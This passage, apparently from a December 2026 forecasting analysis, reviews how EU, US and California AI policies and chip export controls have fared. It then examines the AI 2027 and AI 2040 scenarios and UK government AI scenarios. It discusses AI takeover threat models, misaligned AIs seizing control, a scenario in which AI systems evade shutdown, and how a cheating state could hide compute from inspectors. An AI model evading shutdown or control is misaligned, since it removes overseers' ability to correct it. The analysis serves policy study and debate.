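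The EU's high-risk duties have not met their aim because nobody has to follow them yet. Until December 2027, a company can sell hiring software in the EU without meeting them. Legislators have postponed the duties once, to fixed dates, which is milder than what Congress did to doctors' fees. But the fees case also shows that legislators who postpone a rule once may do so again.

### A chip rule that nobody enforced

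Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the advanced chips used to train AI. In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing worldwide. The rule would have capped chip exports to a middle tier of countries and required the largest US cloud companies to keep at least half of their computing capacity at home. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) describes the aim as keeping the training of the most advanced models in the United States and trusted partner countries.

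The Bureau of Industry and Security gave exporters 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply with most of the AI diffusion rule. Industry and allied governments protested against it. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) reports that two days before the deadline, the new administration told enforcement officials to ignore the rule and promised a replacement. The formal repeal came only in November 2026, in a regulation stating that the rule "has never been enforced". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that companies spent the eighteen months before the repeal unsure which parts were still valid, and that a few technical provisions survive.

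The rule therefore failed in practice before it failed formally. A forecast in early 2025 that the government would repeal it by the end of the year would have been technically wrong, even though the rule was no longer being enforced by May. To count this as a failure, the resolution criterion, the written test that decides whether a forecast event happened, would have had to mention enforcement.

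### Smuggled chips and rented ones

The older controls on exports to China remained in force, but Chinese companies found two ways around them, one of which was to buy smuggled chips. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces active smuggling routes through university purchases and Southeast Asian intermediaries. *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equal to about 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of China's total.

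The range is wide because successful smuggling leaves little evidence. Indictments and press investigations describe chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s. If all of those reached China, the true total would be 375,000 if authorities and journalists had found 80% of the trade, and 3 million if they had found 10%. Epoch AI considers both detection rates possible, and narrows the range by discounting doubtful allegations and making a second estimate from the resale market inside China. Four years into the policy, researchers' estimates of how much is smuggled still differ by a factor of five.

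Chinese companies also rented chips in data centres outside China, which was generally legal. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the Bureau had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export controls. A Chinese laboratory could therefore use a chip in Malaysia that nobody could ship to it without a licence. The companies obeyed the controls and still got the computing power that the controls were supposed to deny them.

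Jeong (2026), in *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존*, an article for the Korean news site iNews24, reports estimates by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The institute estimates that about 24% of Chinese AI companies' computing power comes from Nvidia chips rented abroad and 22% from smuggled ones. Epoch AI's estimate for smuggled chips is higher, at one third, partly because it left overseas data centres out of its total. Excluding them raises the institute's estimate to 22/76, or 29%.

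Whether renting counts as a failure depends on what the government wanted. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested in May that Washington might have left the gap open on purpose, because it let American officials see what Chinese companies were doing, protected US cloud providers' market share and preserved leverage for later. That is possible, but a deliberate gap is hard to distinguish from ordinary inaction.

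The government also loosened the controls. In April 2025 it began to require licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, but it lifted the restriction in July. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials assess licence applications for advanced chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) criticises the mixed signals sent when licensing reopened a path for sales of the more powerful H200 in the same month that Congress showed more interest in restricting remote access.

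The controls have probably met part of their aim. Chinese companies still have far less computing power than American ones. Cottier, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. But the United States would have been ahead without the controls, so the gap doesn't show how much they contributed. The estimates of smuggling and renting suggest that the gap would be considerably larger if the controls had worked as written.

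### The licensing rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that supplies companies headquartered in China with computing power equivalent to about 750 H100s or more. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that meet reporting conditions.

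Before the rule existed, Chinese companies were hurrying to rent chip capacity abroad because they feared new limits, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported on 12 November. After the announcement, the Chinese laboratory Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Moonshot normally leaves six months between major releases. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company expects this gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses overseas access entirely, which assumes that the rule works completely.

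The rule might fail in several ways. Officials will review applications case by case, so a later administration could approve most of them without changing the rule. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, and a company that runs both a shop and an AI laboratory might be tempted to misdescribe its use. The threshold applies to a single data centre or a linked group, so a customer could spread its rentals over unconnected sites, though the scattered chips would be less useful for training a large model. Enforcement also needs staff, and Jeong reports that the government will have 20 export control officers abroad by the end of 2026, up from eight in 2025, and wants 65 a year later if Congress provides the money.

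Two weeks after the rule took effect, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compared two possible futures. In the first, Washington bargains with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent computing power from American cloud providers. In the second, Washington strictly enforces the controls. The table gives the ratio of computing power in the United States to computing power available to Chinese companies in 2030.

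| | China's chip production expands slowly | China's chip production expands quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington bargains** | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| **Washington enforces strictly** | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Unlike the International Energy Agency's scenarios, this set covers all four combinations of policy and technology. It also makes it easy to test opponents' common objection that strict controls push China to build its own chips sooner. If they are right, bargaining goes with slow production and strict enforcement with fast production, and the ratio is 5 to 1 in both cases. If production doesn't depend on the controls, strict enforcement always widens the gap.

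Rhodium considers a muddled path between the two policies most likely. It also says neither policy can be coherent unless the smuggling and unregulated rental routes are closed. The Commerce Department has a poor record of closing them. According to Rhodium, it delayed action for months against Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying computing power to Chinese customers, and restricted trade with it only on 23 November, after press leaks.

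### The commitments made in Seoul

Companies' promises are easier to make and change than laws. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more joined by February 2025. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the levels of risk the company would consider intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Critics quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* called the principles vague and the promises empty.

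Most of the companies published a safety framework. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, included ten of the original 16 signatories (63%) in mid-March 2025, a month after the Paris summit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and others finished theirs only in the days around the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline mattered. Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu AI were among the signatories missing from the list.

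The count depends on whether a draft qualifies. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft in February 2025 and said that a final version would follow within three months, but didn't publish it until August. If xAI's draft doesn't count, the share that met the deadline falls to nine in 16, or 56%.

Several companies have since revised their frameworks, making some stricter and others looser. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks. OpenAI's April 2025 revision allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to do so unilaterally, arguing that if one company paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace.

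A forecaster who only counted published frameworks would have missed these changes. Most signatories kept their specific promise to publish a framework. The more important promise, to hold back a dangerous model, has no date and depends on thresholds that each company sets and can change. Some evidence suggests that the frameworks affect behaviour. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter security and deployment safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with weapons. It still released the model, so the case doesn't test whether a company would hold one back.

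### California's veto and its second attempt

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener to make similar promises compulsory for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations at a cost above $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors every year and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage.

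Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost, although smaller models used in sensitive settings could be just as dangerous, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. He also asked a group of experts for advice.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, another Wiener bill, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 calculations and places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework, report serious safety incidents to the state, and publish information about each new model. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It drops the outside audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and caps fines at $1 million per violation.

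California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and SB 53 later succeeded partly because its aim was smaller. A forecaster in 2024 could have correctly predicted that California would regulate the largest AI models by 2026, yet been wrong to expect that the state could stop a dangerous release under such a law. SB 53 does make the Seoul promises harder to break quietly, since a company that violates its own published framework can be fined. The company may still weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and gives a reason.

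### Why eight policies make a weak base rate

A base rate is the share of similar past cases in which something happened. Calculating one requires deciding what counts as a single policy. One reasonable division follows.

| Policy | Due to start | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US controls on chip exports to China | October 2022 | Started on time; smuggled and rented around, partly loosened |
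| SB 1047 | 2025 | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| US diffusion rule | May 2025 | Never enforced; formally repealed in November 2026 |
| SB 53 | January 2026 | Started on time |
| EU duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | Delayed to December 2027 |
| EU enforcement powers over general-purpose models | August 2026 | Started on time |
| US licensing of remote access | November 2026 | Started on time; existing providers have until February 2027 |
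| EU duties for high-risk systems in products | August 2027 | Delayed to August 2028 |

Four of the eight policies in the table started on time. The table leaves out the Seoul commitments because the companies behaved differently from one another. If the eight policies were independent and typical, a 95% confidence interval for the share that start on time would run from about 16% to 84%, which rules out very little. The share also depends on how policies are divided into entries. Adding entries for the AI Act's bans and its duties for general-purpose models, which both started on time in 2025, would raise it to six in ten.

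The policies are not independent of one another. A single amendment caused both EU delays, Wiener wrote SB 53 after the veto of SB 1047, and the remote access rule exists because the earlier controls had a gap. These policies may not be typical, since all of them attracted a lot of attention and policies that die in committee rarely do. None of them is an international treaty, so they offer little guidance on whether governments would keep an agreement to slow down AI.

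Starting on time is a low standard, too. The 2022 chip controls met it and then leaked heavily. For a policy's survival the evidence is thinner still, because most of these policies are less than a year old and have had little time to fail. The chip controls are the oldest, and no administration has repealed them in about four years. But a policy with a 53% chance of collapse every year would still last four years about one time in twenty, since

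0.47^4 ≈ 0.05.

Four years without a repeal is too short a record to rule out a 50% annual chance of repeal, let alone to distinguish 5% from 20%. Forecasters can lengthen the record by adding older policies such as fuel duty or Medicare's payment limits, but then they have to judge how closely a promise to raise a tax resembles a promise to withhold chips.

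## AI 2027 and AI 2040: a forecast with two endings and a plan that is assumed to work

Governments have not yet made a deal to slow down AI, so there is no record of how such deals fail. The most detailed attempt to imagine such a deal comes from the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a forecast told as a story with two endings. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China make a deal that works. The authors have also given odds that the deal happens, that it breaks down, and that it ends in disaster anyway, which few scenario writers do.

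### Two endings, written for different reasons

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research in 2027. Its AIs design better AIs, which in turn design better ones. This feedback loop, called an "intelligence explosion", leads to superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. In the race ending, the United States and China keep competing, humans lose control of their AIs, and humanity dies out. In the slowdown ending, the leading company gives up some of its lead to make its AIs safer. Humans stay in control, but only a few of them hold power.

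The authors wrote AI 2027 one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. This process produced the race ending. They had not planned a second ending, but added the slowdown ending afterwards because they also wanted to show "a more hopeful way things could end" from roughly the same premises. Readers who see the two endings side by side may give each a 50% chance, but only the race ending began as a best guess.

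The introduction to *AI 2027* gives no odds for either ending. It calls the scenario a best guess and one of many possible futures, and says that the goal is predictive accuracy and that the scenario is not a recommendation. In November 2025 the authors added a note to clear up confusion about the title, saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI and that their medians were somewhat later. *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide by a Japanese consultant (Hamamoto, 2026), reports that Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when the group finished the scenario, while his co-authors' medians ranged from 2031 to 2035, at least four years later than in the scenario.

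### A deal that works

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* begins in a similar world, but its governments act in time. AI dominates the 2028 American election. In 2029 the new president proposes a deal to China, and China accepts. Each country declares where its AI chips are and lets the other's inspectors check. Both stop training new models while engineers fit data centres with monitoring devices, though customers can still use existing models. Most other countries join by the end of the year.

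Research restarts in 2030, and nearly all of it is public, so dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. In 2035 AIs match top human experts in every field, and the countries pause again to work on alignment, the problem of making AIs reliably pursue what people want. Regulators don't let developers move on to superintelligence until 2040. Without the deal, it would have arrived in 2030, according to the launch post for the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen, who led the work, contrasted a transition of "maybe a decade or so" with one of a single year.

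The website describes Plan A as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". The story has governments adopt it because the authors want this to happen, but the later effects are meant as predictions. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo said that everything in the story is a prediction except the key recommendations. He regretted that the authors had not made this clearer, and said some cases were mixed. For example, the group recommends that governments share the profits from AI with everyone, but in the story Americans receive far more than foreigners because the authors think that is what would happen.

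Plan A therefore combines a policy-success scenario with a conditional forecast. The group considers the condition unlikely, so probably nobody will ever be able to check the forecast. *AI 2027* ran a greater risk of being proved wrong. Hamamoto reports that when its authors graded its predictions for 2025, they found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had assumed.

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of both scenarios, explains that America "makes only good choices" in AI 2040, while other countries follow their own interests and thwart America when that benefits them. The plan therefore needs a reason for China to accept it. Alexander argues that China shares many of America's worries about AI and is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it.

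### The four alternatives

*AI 2040* sets Plan A against four other things the United States could do:

- **Plan B:** it sabotages Chinese AI projects and spends the extra lead on safety.
- **Plan C:** it slows down a little, but not enough to lose its lead over China.
- **Plan D:** it races at nearly full speed.
- **Plan S:** it seeks a worldwide halt to the development of more capable AI.

Hamamoto reports the estimates in a supplement by co-author Eli Lifland that compares the plans. The supplement splits Plan C into two versions, and C+ is the one with domestic regulation. The two outcome columns give Lifland's medians, assuming the country attempts the plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range across five of the six authors. "AI takeover" here means that AIs with the wrong goals seize control.

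| Plan | No AI takeover | Great future | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slowdown through domestic regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: slowdown by the leading company | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S: halt | Not given | Not given | Counted under "other" |

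Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. All five authors consider Plan D the most likely.

The table's odds for Plans C and D also serve as rough weights for the two endings of *AI 2027*, which that scenario's introduction lacked. The authors refer readers of Plan D to the race ending and readers of Plan C to the slowdown ending, but they produced the odds more than a year after the scenario. They think the race is more likely, and they don't expect a brief slowdown to be enough to keep AIs under control. Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of an AI takeover under Plan C at about 70%, while their co-author Ryan Greenblatt gives the lowest estimate, about 20%.

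The accounts of Plans B, C and D also show one way Plan A could fail before it begins. In each, the United States and China negotiate, but the talks collapse because the United States will not let China verify U.S. compliance.

### Testing a policy by writing its success

The AI Futures Project calls its method "scenario scrutiny". Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes testing a policy by writing a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. The group thinks that many proposals fail this test because the writer finds a step that nobody would take, or a side effect that the policy's supporters had not mentioned. *AI 2040* suggests that few people try it because testing their own policy may reveal problems they would prefer not to publish, and testing an opponent's is a lot of work for little gain.

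Plan A shows what the method can find. Kokotajlo says inspectors could verify a pause today by feeling whether the chips are cold. But the chips would have to be switched off, so every customer would lose service. Following the deal through its first months exposes this problem and leads to a recommendation that governments can act on now, which is to develop devices that block training but let a data centre serve customers. The group estimates that initial development and manufacturing would cost billions of dollars, but less than ten billion.

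The method assumes that governments adopt the plan, so it cannot show how likely they are to do so. Adding detail makes a story more convincing but less likely, because every detail has to happen. The writer also has to choose dates. In *AI 2040* the deal comes in 2029, a year before AI research would otherwise become fully automated. Kokotajlo now thinks there is an even chance of full automation by the end of 2028. On that estimate, a government that followed the scenario's timetable would have about a 50% chance of being too late.

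Role-playing exercises partly make up for this weakness, because the players can refuse to follow the plan. The group has run about 100. Most start a few months before companies automate AI research, and they usually end with superintelligent AIs that could easily take over if they were misaligned. In about ten of them, the organisers told the players that the United States and China had already agreed informally on something like Plan A. Those exercises went much better on average, but some still ended badly.

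In about two of the games, the governments limited computing power without requiring open research. After several years they had made little progress on alignment. A new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo also recalls a game in which developers solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader, Xi Jinping.

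Ten games are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the players know what the organisers worry about. But the exercises produced a rollback by a newly elected government, which an author describing a plan that succeeds has no reason to include. The exercises could not test whether the two countries would reach a deal, because the organisers had assumed most of that step.

### How the authors expect the deal to fail

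Kokotajlo's greatest worry is that regulators will approve a dangerous AI because they wrongly believe it is safe. The policy would then fail even though everyone obeyed it. *AI 2040* describes this failure in a short branch. Kokotajlo thinks it is most likely in the deal's early years, before regulators have learned much.

He ranks a breakdown of the deal second. It need not have anything to do with AI. If the two countries went to war over Taiwan, for instance, they would probably stop showing each other their research, each would suspect the other of racing, and both would race. One of the plan's co-authors discusses this risk in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, citing the estimate in the group's supplement on "deal decline". It gives an international slowdown about a 50% chance of breaking down or weakening significantly within ten years. If the risk were the same every year,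 that would be a hazard rate of

1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 6.7%.

The authors do not seem to think the risk is constant. Lifland puts it at 35% to 40% within the first five years. Combined with the ten-year figure, this means that a deal that survives five years has only about a 17% to 23% chance of declining in the next five. A forum review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, gives one reason a deal might become safer with age: enforcement is weakest at the start, when it is most needed, and better AI should later make cheating harder to hide.

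The ten-year estimate includes weakening as well as collapse, and Lifland thinks each contributes about half of the risk. The difference matters because a deal that loses some of its inspectors may still prevent a race, unlike one that dissolves overnight.

Alexander uses arms control as evidence of how long such deals last. The START treaties between the United States and Russia limited nuclear weapons for decades, until tensions over Ukraine led to a suspension in 2023. The last treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If the START treaties count as one arrangement that lasted about 30 years, there were two failures in 32 years, or about 6% a year. That is close to the group's estimate, but with only two hand-picked cases, the match could easily be due to chance. Neither deal restricted a technology from which companies could earn trillions of dollars.

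### How much computing power a cheat could hide

A government might also stay in the deal and cheat. Alexander reports that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips, which leaves 1.5% that a country could hide. He says the group calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to turn that much computing power into a decisive advantage.

Other figures from the project are lower. Hamamoto points out that in the main text of *AI 2040*, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, the co-author cites a median estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because a chip that inspectors can't trace may belong to a smuggler's customer rather than a secret government project. Overall, the co-author estimates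 a roughly 20% chance that a secret project overtakes the deal or comes close enough to force the other countries to respond.

Inspectors face a harder job each year, because the scenario lets the world keep building chips. Hamamoto gives two figures that show how much harder. At the start, 0.001% of the world's AI computing power equals about 2,800 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the total is about 280 million. By 2034 the total has reached 60 billion, more than 200 times as much. A hidden 1.5% at the start would be about 4.2 million chips. To notice a stock of that size in 2034, inspectors would have to account for all but

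4.2 million / 60 billion = 0.007%

of the total. On the other hand, a cheat who hid those chips in 2029 and could add none would fall steadily further behind the open projects.

### Why a late collapse could be worse than no deal

This growth in computing power also makes a late collapse more dangerous. When the deal begins, companies are close to automating AI research but do not yet have a large surplus of chips for it. The deal stops the automation while factories keep making chips. If the deal collapses after five years, companies can automate their research immediately with 200 times the computing power, so the intelligence explosion would be faster than if there had been no deal.

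The 80,000 Hours interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, suggested it might take a day instead of a year. Dividing a year by 200 gives just under two days, though research probably wouldn't speed up in proportion to the number of chips. But even a tenfold speedup would shorten a year to about five weeks, leaving governments little time to notice a mistake and respond.

Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, calls this the "dry tinder" problem. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the plan's co-authors, accepts that a collapse with the extra chips intact could easily be riskier than no slowdown at all. As with carbon removal that fails in 2050, the relevant comparison is with a world that never relied on the plan.

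*AI 2040* proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", an arrangement meant to ensure that the new chips do not survive if the deal collapses. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. Neither country could defend its data centres there, so if the deal collapsed, each would destroy its own chips before the other could seize them. Each country could also hold remote switches that disable the other's chips. Both would keep a smaller, agreed stock of chips in storage, in proportion to what they had before the deal.

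Davidson doubts that threatening to destroy a cheating country's data centres would work. A country that carried out the threat can expect to lose its own data centres in return. Much of its economy would depend on them by then, so it might prefer to let the cheating go unpunished. Kokotajlo agrees that the damage would be enormous, but considers this useful because nobody would then destroy data centres over a tariff. He expects countries to do it only to stop something they fear more.

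Kokotajlo also described how the threat could fail. After several quiet years, the United States has a new president who favours AI, and some American companies say they now see a safe path to superintelligence. The other countries are unconvinced but not frightened enough to wreck their economies, so the United States goes ahead. If the safety argument turns out to be wrong, the collapse comes late and with every chip intact. He considers this better than the present course because people would at least have had several years to study the problem.

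How often this happens depends on two probabilities. Suppose that one deal in four collapses outright within ten years, which is half of the group's estimate for decline, and that countries destroy the extra chips in half of those cases. Then

0.25 × (1 − 0.5) = 12.5%

of deals would end in a race with all the additional computing power. The authors give odds for the deal's decline, but the second probability is the one on which Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree.

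Davidson would stop countries from building new data centres and let AI software improve instead. If that deal broke down, countries couldn't race faster until they had new chips. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative but prefers the original plan, partly because governments can't uninvent an algorithm the way they can destroy a data centre. Extra computing power also lets developers use safer but less efficient methods. Finally, he suspects that new kinds of AI are more dangerous than more copies of existing ones.

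### What a fragile deal means for a complete halt

An unreliable deal might seem to favour Plan S, since there is more reason to stop when safeguards can't be counted on. Some people in online forums discussing the plan also wanted a halt for political reasons, and one argued in *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* that recent political momentum pointed much more towards Plan S than Plan A.

The authors draw the opposite conclusion from the risk of collapse. If a halt breaks down after several years, the race resumes from about the same level of AI, and researchers have had only weaker systems to study. Under Plan A, they would have spent those years working on more capable AIs, with help from those AIs. The co-author who cites the 50% estimate says it makes Plan S worse than Plan A. Kokotajlo adds that he might switch to Plan S if he came to believe countries could make stable deals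 lasting decades.

This argument depends on governments carrying out the plan to destroy the new chips. The risk of collapse counts against Plan A too, and its collapse could release far more computing power than the collapse of a halt that also stopped countries from building new data centres. If governments would reliably destroy the chips, the extra safety research makes Plan A the better choice. Otherwise, the group's own reasoning about the danger of accumulated chips supports a halt.

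Hamamoto reports that the authors think Plan S might be better than Plan A and would be harder for inexpert regulators to get wrong. This is a large concession, because Kokotajlo considers regulators' mistakes the most likely way for Plan A to fail. The choice between the plans therefore depends partly on whether you worry more about a bad decision while the deal holds or about what happens if it breaks down.

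### The stated odds

Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in their summary of the interview, report that the authors give Plan A "or something like it" a 5–20% chance of happening. Even then, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. The share of all futures in which the plan happens and avoids catastrophe is therefore

- Low end: 0.05 × 0.85 ≈ 4%
- High end: 0.20 × 0.85 = 17%

Most of the remaining 83% to 96% of futures follow one of the other plans, and some avoid disaster. Lifland gives Plans B to D a 10% to 25% chance of leading to a great future.

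The comparison supplement has lower figures, which Hamamoto last checked at the end of October 2026. Combining the table's 3–15% with the authors' individual estimates of 70% to 81% for avoiding an AI takeover under Plan A gives about 2% to 12%. The lower figures may reflect a stricter definition of Plan A than "something like it", rather than a change of mind. However, Kokotajlo has at least once changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan. Lawfare lists the reasons for this among the topics of a podcast interview, but its description does not say whether his estimate rose or fell.

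The 15% is also hard to reconcile with the estimate for decline. Kokotajlo thinks that humans would more likely than not lose control of AI in a race under current conditions. If half of all deals declined and each decline led back to a race that dangerous, then decline alone would cause a catastrophe in at least

0.5 × 0.5 = 25%

of Plan A futures, before counting any mistakes by regulators. If only outright collapses led back to a race, the figure would be about 12.5%, which would leave very little room for the failure he considers most likely. Perhaps he thinks that a later race would be safer, or that the deal is more durable than the supplement implies. It is also possible that his 15% applies only to a deal that holds. Each reading gives a different answer to someone deciding whether to support the plan.

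Estimates of how well Plan A would turn out vary even more. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the co-authors, gives a 95% chance of a great future if the world carries out the plan well for ten years, 50% for a crude slowdown that only caps computing power, and 20% with no slowdown. Lifland's figure for Plan A is 42%, which covers a range of ways the plan might be carried out. The two estimates therefore answer different questions, though the two writers may also disagree.

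### Whether governments would adopt it

Kokotajlo thinks a major deal with China is unlikely, as is any measure that makes companies go much slower than they could. He thinks complete openness about research is probably the least likely part of the plan. He defends the plan by arguing that people in Washington know what is politically possible today but are poor judges of what will be possible after AI has disrupted the economy for a few more years.

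A commenter on the launch post thought the scenario left its main political assumption unstated. By 2028, politicians in the story think about AI as the AI safety community does, and see it as inseparable from competition with China. The commenter doubted that real politicians would, and noted that the scenario leaves out a simpler response, a government takeover of the AI companies. The commenter argued that politicians who came to believe in superintelligence would hardly leave it in private hands. This is a strong objection because the crisis that makes Plan A possible also makes more drastic policies possible, and some of them are easier to explain to voters.

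According to Hamamoto's summary of the exchange, Séb Krier, who comments on AI policy, argued that the scenario format locks in a story's assumptions and makes it look more coherent than it should. He also thought that the plan could expand state power and that the authors had paid too little attention to questions such as Taiwan. They replied that the plan spreads power, does not nationalise companies, and lets governments learn by trying, but they later softened this reply and withdrew two of its claims. Their answer on state power is reasonable, because each country would regulate its own companies and the public could see what the regulators were doing. It does not address Krier's point about coherence, which applies to any scenario whose main policy has to succeed.

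James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubted that the American economy could realistically grow by about 50% in 2032, as it does in the story. He also doubted that the public would accept most people later losing their jobs. The authors say they are uncertain about the exact numbers. Pethokoukis's second doubt matters more for the deal's survival, since voters who have lost their jobs could elect a government that wants to end the deal.

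In a forum review also titled *AI 2040*, another critic expects that trying the plan would not achieve the authors' goals. The terms of the deal give some grounds for this. At first the countries agree only to let each other see their research, and they argue over everything else case by case. Kokotajlo considers this realistic about how great powers behave, but the deal therefore starts without an agreed way to settle the disputes most likely to end it.

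*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, answers the general complaint that the story is improbable. He argues that some unlikely things do happen, so a scenario without any would be even less likely. He is right, but this argument applies equally well to every surprising scenario, so it gives no reason to expect this particular surprise.

Political support for slowing down has grown since July. Hamamoto lists an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. Hamamoto also lists a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee at the end of September.

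The group has also changed its advice, and now suggests that the United States may do better to regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match the rules. Kokotajlo says feedback persuaded him that this order is more plausible and more effective, and he wishes the scenario had shown it. Negotiators would have something to offer, and the country would gain some protection even if the talks failed. If China refused, the result would be close to Plan C+, for which Lifland puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at 45% instead of 72%.

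## The UK government's AI scenarios and similar sets without probabilities

Kokotajlo and his co-authors gave odds that their deal with China would happen and that it would break down. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, gives no such odds. It describes five futures so that officials in every department can test their policies against the same set. The office, which advises ministers on science, worked with the technology ministry and the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and deliberately kept British policy out of the scenarios.

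### How the office built the set

For an earlier set in 2023, the office chose five factors that were important to the future of AI and very uncertain, and gave each one two extreme outcomes for 2030. The team removed the implausible and incoherent ones from the 32 possible combinations, which left 13, and experts voted to choose a final five. The 2026 set largely keeps the same factors but makes job losses a separate sixth one, and each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on every factor.

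| | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Distribution and model access | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The scores are relative, so even with a capability score of 1, AI in 2030 is substantially more capable than it was in mid-2026. "Security" covers both whether AI systems stay under human control and how much harm people do with them. No factor measures how well governments regulate AI. Global cooperation comes closest, but it also covers military rivalry and the supply of chips.

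### What the five scenarios assume about government

In **Slow Burn**, AI progress slows after 2028. Legal liability, public opposition and unreliable systems discourage organisations from giving AI much freedom, and governments use trade controls to limit access to chips and other inputs. Hostile states still send AI agents to argue with voters before elections, but defensive AI generally keeps up with attackers. Governance partly works, in large part because progress has slowed.

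In **Open Frontier**, governments try to govern AI and fail. AI is no more capable in this scenario, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have nearly caught up with the best private ones. Western governments have rules, but these have little influence over the Chinese systems that dominate outside the United States and Europe. Users can easily remove safeguards, and some AI systems have evaded shutdown.

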